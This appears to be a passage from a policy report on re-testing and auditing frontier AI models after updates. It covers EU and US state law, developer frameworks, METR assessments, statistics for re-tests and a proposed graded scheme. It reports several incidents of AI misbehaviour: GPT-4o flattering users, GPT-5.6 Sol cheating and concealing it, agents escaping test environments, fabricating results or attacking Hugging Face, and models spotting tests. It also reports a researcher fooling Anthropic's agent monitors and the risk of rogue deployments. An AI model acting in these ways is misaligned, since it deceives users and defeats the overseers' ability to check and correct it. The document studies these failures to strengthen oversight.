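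The Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions on 6 November. It asked how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and which incidents had happened in Europe, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the companies had filed incident reports but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She also said the companies did not always know what their own agents were doing. Her office was still analysing the replies to the first requests, and she said a formal investigation could follow.

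Virkkunen described outside testing of very capable models as an obligation under the AI Act. If the Commission holds companies to that, they will find it harder to rely on the Code's exemptions. But the questions made public so far are about outside testing, monitoring and escapes from test environments. They don't show how the Commission would treat a company that changed a model without updating its report first.

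### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 share much of their wording. They cover models whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the EU's threshold. All three require the developer to publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model" (SB 53, quoted in Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025).

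California's law has applied since 1 January 2026. New York's governor signed an amended version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois passed its law in 2026, but the law's main duties for large developers start on 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

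None of the three laws defines a substantial modification. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes this omission in the Illinois law. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue has to publish a "frontier AI framework" that explains, among other things, how it decides when a model has changed enough to need a new report. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* lists the same requirement for New York. Two companies could therefore make identical changes and only one would have to publish a new report.

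New York could define the term most easily, since it might not need to pass another law. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* explains that the state's law creates an office in its Department of Financial Services that can adopt rules.

The reports need to include little about model versions. The engrossed Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires them to list the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, but they do not have to specify which snapshot anyone tested. A system card counts as a report, and even OpenAI's original card for o1 would probably have met most of these requirements.

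The bill's definition of deployment also excludes giving someone access to a model mainly for research or evaluation. A developer can therefore send METR an early snapshot without publishing anything about it. That seems reasonable, because a reporting duty could discourage companies from giving outsiders early access. But the bill doesn't require the developer to describe how the released model differs from that snapshot.

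California's SB 53 omits the annual outside audits that an earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required, according to the law firm ZwillGen. Illinois is the only state that requires such audits, according to DLA Piper (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* explains that each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first counts as large, whichever is later.

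The Illinois auditor examines the company, not a particular model. In the engrossed text, the audit report must cover whether the developer substantially complied with the law, any material departures, how well its internal controls work, the auditor's methods and the information reviewed. It need not name a model version, include test conversations or compare a tested snapshot with the shipped one. An auditor could therefore give a clean report on a company whose models had changed several times that year.

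Such an audit could still help, because the developer must comply with its own framework and the auditor can check whether it has applied its definition of a substantial modification consistently. If the developer promised in its framework to do a new assessment after any reinforcement learning, for example, she could ask for the training records and look for updates it never assessed. She has a right to see all the materials reasonably necessary for her work, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer must publish a redacted copy of her report within 30 days of receiving it.

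Illinois and New York can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. Only the Illinois attorney general can bring a case under that state's Act, so an outside evaluator or a user can't sue a company under it for failing to report an update.

Illinois also requires large developers to register from 2027 and to renew the registration after a "material change". The term refers to changes in the registration information, such as the company's owners, addresses and contacts, and not to retraining a model.

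Other American proposals focus on who should do the auditing. As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 would have had private bodies certify models, and AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to register with the state. DLA Piper also describes a federal draft that would license independent verifiers and a Virginia law that orders a study of the idea.

### OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks

Both companies had frameworks for catastrophic risk before any of these laws took effect. Such frameworks used to be promises that a company could break without legal penalty. In Illinois, a large developer that fails to follow its published frontier AI framework will be liable to a fine, so the framework's exact wording matters more.

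The April 2025 edition of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that can improve itself. Under the framework, OpenAI assesses each new frontier model before release. It also reassesses an existing model if a significant change in how the model is offered means the earlier assessment no longer reasonably applies. An incremental update needs a new assessment only if it brings an unexpectedly large increase in capability. OpenAI can't discover such an increase without testing, so the rule works only if the company runs some tests on every update.

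OpenAI ran severe-risk tests on the version of GPT-4.5 it shipped, but not on the version of o1 it shipped. In August 2026, after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test, OpenAI said it would rewrite its safety rules.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to include a numerical trigger for reassessment. From October 2024, it called for a full new assessment when a model was notably more capable than the last one assessed, defined as a fourfold increase in effective computing power or six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and similar methods. The second threshold was unusual because it accounted for small updates that add up to a large change.

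Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026 and is built around Risk Reports and published safety roadmaps. A regular report can cover many small updates, but it may appear long after users have received them. Anthropic also dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Earlier, when it tested Claude Opus 4 for dangerous capabilities, it had included the final release candidates.

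After the problems with Claude Code and GPT-4o, Anthropic and OpenAI made promises about their models' everyday behaviour. These promises address ordinary updates more directly than either company's framework for catastrophic risk. But they are not part of those frameworks, so a law that penalises a company for breaking its framework would not normally apply to them.

### The promises of September 2026

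In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay of 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei committed the company to embedded evaluators, outside testers who work inside a developer. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. An embedded evaluator could learn about late training as it happened and ask for another test before launch, which an evaluator with a week's access to one snapshot can't do. OpenAI had not yet named a partner when Constantin reported on its talks about such access.

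On 29 September, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. The accord could bring outside auditors into companies more than a year before Illinois requires them. How much the auditors can say about a changed model will depend on whether the companies let them test models or only review procedures.

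### Applying the rules to the GPT-4o update

None of the laws applied in April 2025, when OpenAI released the update that made GPT-4o flatter its users. Even if all of them had applied then, OpenAI probably would not have had to test the update for flattery, notify a regulator or call in outside evaluators before releasing it.

The EU's Code provides the strongest case that OpenAI had a duty to assess its ChatGPT update. The update was deliberate, involved more post-training and materially changed how the model tended to behave. ChatGPT also had a very large number of users, and the Code lists public mental health among the examples companies should consider when looking for systemic risks. If OpenAI had recognised that the update undermined its case for the model's safety, it would have had to complete a full assessment before release.

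But the duty depends on what the company has reasonable grounds to believe. Before launch, OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, and its only warning was its expert testers' unease. The AI Office could argue that this warning, together with the new reward signal, should have been enough. OpenAI would probably have had the stronger case before launch, partly because it had not run the relevant test.

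OpenAI might also have used the "similarly safe" exemption. GPT-4o was on the market before the Code came out, so an earlier version could have served as the reference model. The update would probably have scored about the same as that version on benchmarks for weapons or hacking, and OpenAI knew of no difference in behaviour that it considered dangerous.

Once users began to complain, OpenAI would have had much better grounds for updating its report, but by then it was already withdrawing the new model version. If OpenAI had learned that the model had caused serious harm to someone's mental or physical health, the Code would also have required it to report the incident within 15 days. The Reddit post about stopping a medicine would have been a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show that serious harm occurred.

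The American laws would have been even less likely to apply. OpenAI has not published how much computing power it used to train GPT-4o, but the amount was probably below the states' threshold. Even for a larger model, the laws define catastrophic risk as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A chatbot that gave harmful encouragement to thousands of people in separate conversations would not obviously fit that definition. If OpenAI had considered the update a substantial modification, it would have had to publish a report, but would not have had to mention flattery in it.

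OpenAI's own framework would not have caught the problem either. The April 2025 edition came out nine days before the update and no longer tracked persuasion as a risk. The update did not make the model much better at hacking or biology, so the framework gave OpenAI no reason to treat it as more than routine.

That left the Model Spec, which explicitly discouraged sycophancy. None of the laws covered here requires a company to test a model against its behaviour specification or to tell anyone when an update makes the model violate it. The Code comes closest because the Model Report must include the specification and the system prompt, so the AI Office would have a copy of both. But a company doesn't have to update the report just because it replaces one of them. Illinois prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk and about a large developer's compliance with its safety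 framework, but has no similar rule for promises about honesty or flattery. Ordinary consumer-protection law may apply to a company that misdescribes its product, but it doesn't generally require the company to test each update before release.

### The main duties compared

| Instrument | What counts as a change | Who must do what, and when | Who receives the result | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
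| EU AI Act, with the Code of Practice | Anything that materially undermines the company's case that the risks are acceptable | The company reassesses the model before releasing a deliberate change that has this effect, and otherwise within a reasonable time; its most capable models normally need a new report every six months | The AI Office, normally within five business days of internal approval | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking the Act |
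| California SB 53 | A "substantially modified" model, by the developer's own criteria | The developer publishes a transparency report by the time of release | The public | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | As in California | As in California | The public | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois SB 315, main duties from 2028 | As in California | As in California, and a large developer also hires an independent auditor each year | The public; state officials also receive the redacted audit report | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
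| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | A significant change in how OpenAI offers the model, or an unexpectedly large gain in capability | OpenAI reassesses the model | OpenAI's internal safety reviewers and leadership | None of its own |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.0 | Changes that affect the company's assessment of catastrophic risk | Anthropic covers them in its Risk Reports | The public | None of its own |

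## When a changed model should be tested again

Most of these laws and policies let the developer decide when a change is big enough to require a new test. An auditor who wants a firmer rule has to agree on one with the developer before the model changes. She could test the exact release before launch, test an earlier snapshot and allow a safety margin, assess the whole company at intervals, or monitor the model continuously. Each design has serious defenders and suits some risks better than others.

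### Testing the exact release before launch

Testing the exact release is more reliable than reasoning about it from an earlier version. If the auditor has tested the weights that users will get, nobody needs to argue about how the last two weeks of training changed the model. In the invented example of the chatbot that must not deny being an AI, she could set her margin *d* to zero if the rest of the served configuration also matched, at least on launch day.

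The main difficulty is time, because the final version exists only shortly before launch, so either the testers hurry or the developer waits. The EU's Code of Practice suggests at least 20 working days for most outside evaluations. If OpenAI had held back each of GPT-4o's five major first-year updates for 20 working days, testing would have taken 100 working days, or about two-fifths of a working year. OpenAI could have developed the next update during testing, but every improvement would have reached users about a month later.

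Testing the final version can also give an unclear result. METR had the final snapshot of GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model cheated so often that its estimated time horizon depended on how METR scored the cheating. It was about 11 hours if METR counted those attempts as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust. It based its conclusion that the model was not far ahead of others partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend.

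METR also thinks ordinary tests before release cannot settle some questions about a model's conduct. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating and concealment were fairly obvious, and METR was reassured that OpenAI had caught and reported them. If a later model seemed to misbehave less, it might have improved or learned to avoid detection. METR calls the difference "impossible to validate in a traditional pre-deployment evaluation paradigm", because an evaluator would need deep access to the developer's internal systems. For example, the evaluator would want to know whether the developer had trained the model against its own written reasoning, which could teach it to hide its intentions.

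### Testing an earlier snapshot with a safety margin

People who favour a safety margin would rather give evaluators a nearly finished model and plenty of time than the final model and a few days. They see no need to test the final model if the earlier version falls well short of a dangerous level and late training could not plausibly close the gap.

Anthropic's former rule called for a new assessment after a fourfold increase in effective computing power, and it depended on a margin of this kind. The company also applied the idea to the risk that a model might sabotage human efforts to control it. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic argued that its assessment of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 also applied to future models within a specified scope.

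Suppose a developer considers a model dangerous once it can complete 40-hour tasks half the time, and an early snapshot can complete 10-hour tasks at that rate. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports METR's finding that the length of tasks models can complete half the time had doubled about every seven months over six years. At that pace, another month of development would bring the model to about 11 hours, and at twice that pace, to about 12. Late training would have to improve the model much faster than either pace to reach 40 hours.

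The margin is only as reliable as the test used to measure it. AISI's results for Claude Mythos Preview suggest that hacking ability can rise noticeably between two snapshots of one model. Some tests have also become too easy to show that a model is safely below a limit. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the company's document, notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of whether AI can automate its research have saturated.

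A margin works less well for conduct than for capabilities because developers shape conduct mainly in post-training, which is often still under way when evaluators get their snapshot. Two models with the same post-training and slightly different amounts of pre-training would probably behave much alike, but two that differ in the last third of their post-training might not. Capabilities depend more on pre-training and on large amounts of computing power, which a developer can't greatly increase in the final two weeks.

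Conduct also follows no steady trend that an auditor could use to calculate a margin. In the experiment by Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, one round of training cut o3's rate of covert actions about thirtyfold. Training can raise a rate too, as OpenAI found when one update made GPT-4o sycophantic. If the auditor in the invented example allowed for a thirtyfold rise from her measured rate of 0.2%, she could say only that the shipped version's rate was below 6%. To promise a rate below 0.2% with the same allowance, she would have to show that the snapshot's rate was below 1 in 15,000, which would take about 45,000 conversations without a violation.

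An auditor could justify a smaller margin if the developer promised to add only training that seems to have little effect on refusals, such as reinforcement learning on mathematics. But a short test of the final version would usually be a better use of the auditor's time.

### Assessing the company at intervals

METR now prefers to assess a company periodically when the concern is misalignment, meaning that a model might pursue aims its developer did not intend. A developer's employees may use its most capable model for months before the public does. If that model escaped control, it could do damage before a test timed for the public release took place. In November 2025 METR announced that it would assess each developer as an entity and combine the results into reports on the industry.

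METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes the pilot, which covered 16 February to 16 March and in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and answered questions about how it used and monitored AI internally. METR combined this with its own tests, published research and reports of incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that there were 44 incidents, including some in which agents broke out of test environments or fabricated results.

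METR also drew on several weeks one of its researchers spent at Anthropic testing the software that monitors the company's AI agents. Acting as a misbehaving model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. METR added that the monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they could also have read the researcher's notes, as they can read a model's reasoning.

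METR concluded that agents inside the companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It did not think they could have kept one going if the company had seriously tried to shut it down. METR expected this to become more plausible within months.

The companies had less control over the report than in METR's earlier work. METR wrote a private report for each company, which then decided what non-public information METR could publish. No company had the right to approve the public report, though each saw a draft a week before publication. But any company could have left the pilot silently until it approved the use of its information. Companies could also remove or anonymise details, and METR mentioned this only when it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions.

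METR said that its need for good relations with the companies had affected the work. It left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to its main conclusions, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It wrote that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

A periodic assessment can reveal problems that build up over many small updates, and it can show whether a company follows its own rules about re-testing. It is much worse at catching a fault that lasts only a few days. With two assessment periods a year, each as long as the pilot's, a four-day fault like GPT-4o's would overlap with one of them less than a fifth of the time. METR also published its findings on 19 May, two months after the assessment period ended. The pilot was not meant to examine whether each company's public chatbot followed its behaviour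 specification, and it did not do so.

METR lists a second exercise for August to October 2026. This appears to be the investigation it published on 5 November, which covered only Anthropic and examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that METR spent 11 weeks on it and found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR had tentatively planned to repeat the pilot late in the year, but this study was narrower and deeper, so its results can't show how the risks at the four companies had changed since March.

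METR had even better access this time. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, it received data on training and scores for unreleased models, and it interviewed about 15 key employees. But Anthropic could redact anything, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could say publicly that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. That is a reasonable concern about research methods, but it would be a much weaker reason for withholding the date of an update or the results of a test for flattery.

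### Auditing continuously

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that an accurate audit finding may become misleading in some respects "within days or weeks". They want each finding to state the assumptions it depends on and to lapse automatically when one of them fails. The auditor in the invented example might write that her 0.2% figure applies only while the hashes of the weights and system prompt stay the same. If the company replaced snapshot A with snapshot B, the finding would lapse that day, even if nobody had yet shown that B behaved differently.

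Brundage and colleagues divide audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) according to how much confidence they justify. At AAL-1, which they call the peak of current practice, the auditor examines a particular system over a limited time and relies heavily on what the company tells her. At AAL-2 she examines the company as a whole, sees more non-public information and depends less on the company's statements. AAL-3 requires still more, and at AAL-4 she verifies the company's claims continuously and can rule out significant deception. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They accept that nobody can yet carry out an audit at AAL-3 or AAL-4.

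Even in a mature auditing system, Brundage and colleagues would reserve continuous automated checks for things that change quickly, such as an API's behaviour or configuration. They suggest periodic assessments for things that change slowly, such as a company's safety culture, and reviews after major events such as a new release or a serious incident.

A recent lapse at Anthropic supports the case for those automated checks. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier, which affected the company's assessment of chemical and biological risks. A daily check that known harmful requests still triggered the right filters might have found such a gap much sooner.

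The closest thing to a continuous outside audit began at Anthropic in October 2026. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and Anthropic's practices, and METR may publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted content. METR can't see customer data, so it would probably have to rely on test conversations or Anthropic's own summaries to learn how a model treats real users.

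Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, who objected that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He thought they would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents and would inevitably miss things. Automated checks could reduce the load, but ordinary maintenance would also trigger many of them, so six people would need a rule for deciding which alarms to investigate.

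### Approving changes in advance, as with medical software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has faced a similar problem with medical software. A manufacturer normally has to apply to the FDA again before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. That would be a slow way to maintain software that improves with new data. Since December 2022, US law has let manufacturers include a "predetermined change control plan" in an application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without applying again.

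The FDA's guidance on AI-enabled devices, which it finalised in December 2024, recommends that a plan have three parts:

1. A description of the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make.
2. A protocol for making each change, which covers the data, the retraining, the tests with their pass marks, and how the update will reach users.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together, and of how the protocol controls the risks.

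Imagine a program that flags possible bleeding in brain scans. Its maker expects hospitals to buy new scanners and intends to retrain the program on their images. Under the update plan, the company might be able to release a new version only if it finds at least 95% of the bleeds in a sealed set of test scans, with no more false alarms than before. If the company wanted the program to look for tumours as well, it would have to apply to the FDA again, because the program would have a new purpose.

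Developers of language models could set the pass mark for a test before they see the results. Before the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, OpenAI could have decided what level of sycophancy would block the launch. Doing so would also have required it to develop a test for sycophancy.

The FDA's approach fits language models less well in other respects. The scan-reading program does one task, and doctors can usually establish the right answers. People use a chatbot for almost anything, and a change made for one purpose can affect unrelated conversations. A plan that required only coding tests after a change in coding data would have missed the emergent misalignment that Betley and colleagues found. For a language model, the plan should therefore require the same core set of behavioural tests after any change to the weights.

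The FDA can also reject a plan. No regulator has comparable authority over whether a chatbot follows its developer's behaviour specification, so for now the plan would have to be part of the developer's contract with its auditor. The auditor should keep some test prompts secret, as the scan-reading company would with its test scans, so the developer can't train the model to pass.

### How many conversations a re-test needs

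The size of a re-test depends on what the auditor wants to show. If a model's true violation rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no violations in *n* independent conversations is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, the auditor needs about 3,000 conversations with no violations, because a model at exactly that rate would produce no violations in that many conversations only 5% of the time (*n* = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999).

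A model can meet the limit and still fail this test. A model with a true rate of 1 in 2,000, half the permitted rate, would commit at least one violation in 3,000 conversations 78% of the time. The auditor could plan a larger test instead, in which she could allow one violation in about 4,700 conversations or two in about 6,300. She has to choose the size beforehand, because adding conversations whenever she finds a violation would make the result look more certain than it is.

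Comparing two versions requires a different calculation. If the old version's rate is *p*<sub>1</sub> and the new one's is *p*<sub>2</sub>, the number of conversations needed with each is approximately

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)] / (*p*<sub>2</sub> − *p*<sub>1</sub>)²

The factor 7.85 comes from the usual 5% significance level and a power of 80%. For rates of 1% and 2%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.0295 / 0.0001, or about 2,300 conversations per version.

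| What the auditor wants to show | Conversations needed |
|---|---|
| The rate is below 1% (no violations seen) | About 300 |
| The rate is below 0.1% (no violations seen) | About 3,000 |
| The rate is below 0.01% (no violations seen) | About 30,000 |
| The rate has risen from 5% to 20% | About 75 per version |
| The rate has risen from 1% to 2% | About 2,300 per version |
| The rate has risen from 0.1% to 0.2% | About 23,500 per version |

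A very small test will therefore usually reveal a large change in a common behaviour, such as an update that makes a model flatter users in 20% of suitable test conversations instead of 5%. Ruling out a small change in a rare behaviour takes far more conversations. In the invented example, suppose snapshots A and B both have a true rate of 0.2%. To have an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that B's rate exceeds A's by no more than 0.1 percentage points, the auditor would need about 25,000 conversations with each snapshot.

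These figures assume that the conversations are independent. If she asked 30 questions 100 times each, her 3,000 answers would cover only 30 situations. With a modest correlation of 0.1 between answers to the same question, they would be worth only about 275 independent answers. If she saw no violations, she could conclude that the rate was below about 1.1%, but only for questions like those 30.

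Testing many behaviours at once makes false alarms more likely. If the auditor compares two identical versions on 20 behaviours at the 5% level, she has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. She could repeat any test that raises an alarm with new conversations and act only if the second result agrees, which would cut that chance to about 5%. However, her chance of detecting a real change of the planned size would fall from 80% to 64%, so she might want larger tests for the most serious behaviours.

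A larger sample doesn't help if the model recognises the test. METR's *Notes* summarises a November 2026 experiment in which AI agents examined 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because a setting looked fake or a task looked like a trap. An auditor could therefore run 3,000 conversations without a violation and learn mainly how the model behaves when it suspects a test. She should vary the scenarios between versions and check how often the possibility of being in a test appears in each version's reasoning.

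### A graded scheme for re-testing

The table below draws on the designs above, the FDA's approach, and the cases and experiments described earlier. No developer or regulator has adopted it, and an auditor could reasonably set some of its boundaries differently.

| Response | Changes that call for it | Who does what |
|---|---|---|
| Log entry | A repair to a part that the finding doesn't depend on, such as an image encoder when the finding concerns text; a return to a configuration that the auditor has already tested | The developer records the new hashes and the time |
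| Short regression test | A new system prompt; different filters or thinking time; new chips or serving software; precision lowered to 8 bits | The developer runs the agreed tests before release and sends the auditor the results |
| Fresh outside test | Any further training of the weights; precision below 8 bits; a failed regression test; a serious incident | The developer also runs the regression test before release, and the auditor tests the new version within four weeks |
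| Notice before release | A change aimed at the audited behaviour, or one that could foreseeably make it worse, such as a reward based on users' approval or the removal of a safeguard | The developer tells the auditor 20 working days ahead, so that she can test before launch |

Any training of the weights calls for an outside test because its effects are hard to predict from a description. The test can be short, since checking a few commitments in several thousand conversations takes far less work than METR does to estimate the most dangerous things a new model could do.

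The developer should compare each new version with the last one the auditor tested. If it compared each version only with the one before, small declines could add up unnoticed. For example, if the rule allowed each update to raise the rate of false denials by 0.1 percentage points, the rate could go from 0.2% to 0.7% after five updates, which is how many GPT-4o had in its first year. A finding should also expire after about six months, even if the developer has made only minor changes.

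An incident should trigger a new test even if the developer has changed nothing, because it can reveal a fault that the earlier test missed. METR has proposed that developers log incidents in which AI agents seriously misbehave and have independent researchers investigate the worst of them. The Decoder reports that the investigators would run the models involved and look for the cause in the training data. An auditor could use their findings to write new test scenarios, then run these on the current version and on the version she originally audited, if the developer has kept it.

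If a model is harming people, the developer should be able to release an emergency patch immediately and have the auditor review it afterwards. The developer would log the change and the reason for it at release, run the regression test within three days and arrange an outside test within four weeks. If it missed either deadline, the original audit finding would no longer apply to the product. The developer should also publish how many emergency patches it makes, so that outsiders can see whether it is using the exception to avoid giving notice.

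Under this scheme, OpenAI could have changed GPT-4o's system prompt on that Sunday night in April 2025 as it did. If an auditor had already tested the earlier version, OpenAI could have restored it with only a log entry. The patch for people in distress that October was less urgent. OpenAI could have told an auditor about it while clinicians were still advising the company, without delaying the release.

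The April update would have required notice because of its new reward signal, and an auditor would have had 20 working days to test for flattery. The scheme would have been less useful against Anthropic's serving faults in August 2025. Changes to the serving software would have required a regression test, but Anthropic's own evaluations missed the decline in quality. Auditors would still need users' complaints and continuous checks to catch such faults.

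### Cost, pace and who pays

Simple tests of conduct cost little to run. At an assumed price of $20 per million tokens and 500 tokens per conversation, comparing two versions with 2,300 conversations each would cost about $46. For a margin of 0.1 points, the auditor needs 25,000 conversations per version, which would cost about $500 in total. Writing realistic scenarios and checking the results would cost much more than the computing.

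Tests in which a model works alone for hours are too expensive to repeat thousands of times. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for each attempt at its simulated attack on a company network. If every attempt used the full allowance, 2,300 attempts with each of two versions would cost $460,000 even at $1 per million tokens. Evaluators will have to keep judging long tasks from a few attempts, so a safety margin makes more sense for those tasks than trying to measure a small difference between versions.

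The supply of skilled people probably limits outside testing more than money does. Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR, la organización que Anthropic propone* (2026) reports that METR raised $71 million in six months. But according to Business Standard, its chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said that it still struggles to hire enough researchers. METR lists only four reports on evaluations of particular models that it did in partnership with developers between August 2025 and September 2026. An organisation working at that pace could not fully evaluate every update, which is another reason to let developers run the routine tests and have outsiders repeat a sample of them.

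METR depends mainly on donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, though companies give it access and free tokens. According to Infobae, it also refuses money from those companies and their employees. This protects it from one conflict of interest, but it still needs the companies' cooperation, and the *Frontier Risk Report* shows that this can affect what it publishes. Donors may also lose interest in paying for the same test for flattery several times a year.

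Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will fund an evaluation by the consulting firm Accenture, with which it already runs a joint business group, while non-profit evaluators would use their own money. A group of evaluators objected in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the companies they assess. A firm with such business could lose far more than an audit fee if it published an unwelcome finding.

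Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties and that standard terms prevent companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. They also call for payment arrangements that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. For instance, every large developer could pay into a common fund, and an independent body could choose the auditor and pay her the same fee whatever she found. Each developer's contribution could rise with the number of updates that need an outside test, so a company that retrains its model every few weeks would pay more than one that retrains twice a year. That might tempt a company to describe new training as a minor change, but the auditor could catch this by comparing the hashes of the weights in the log.
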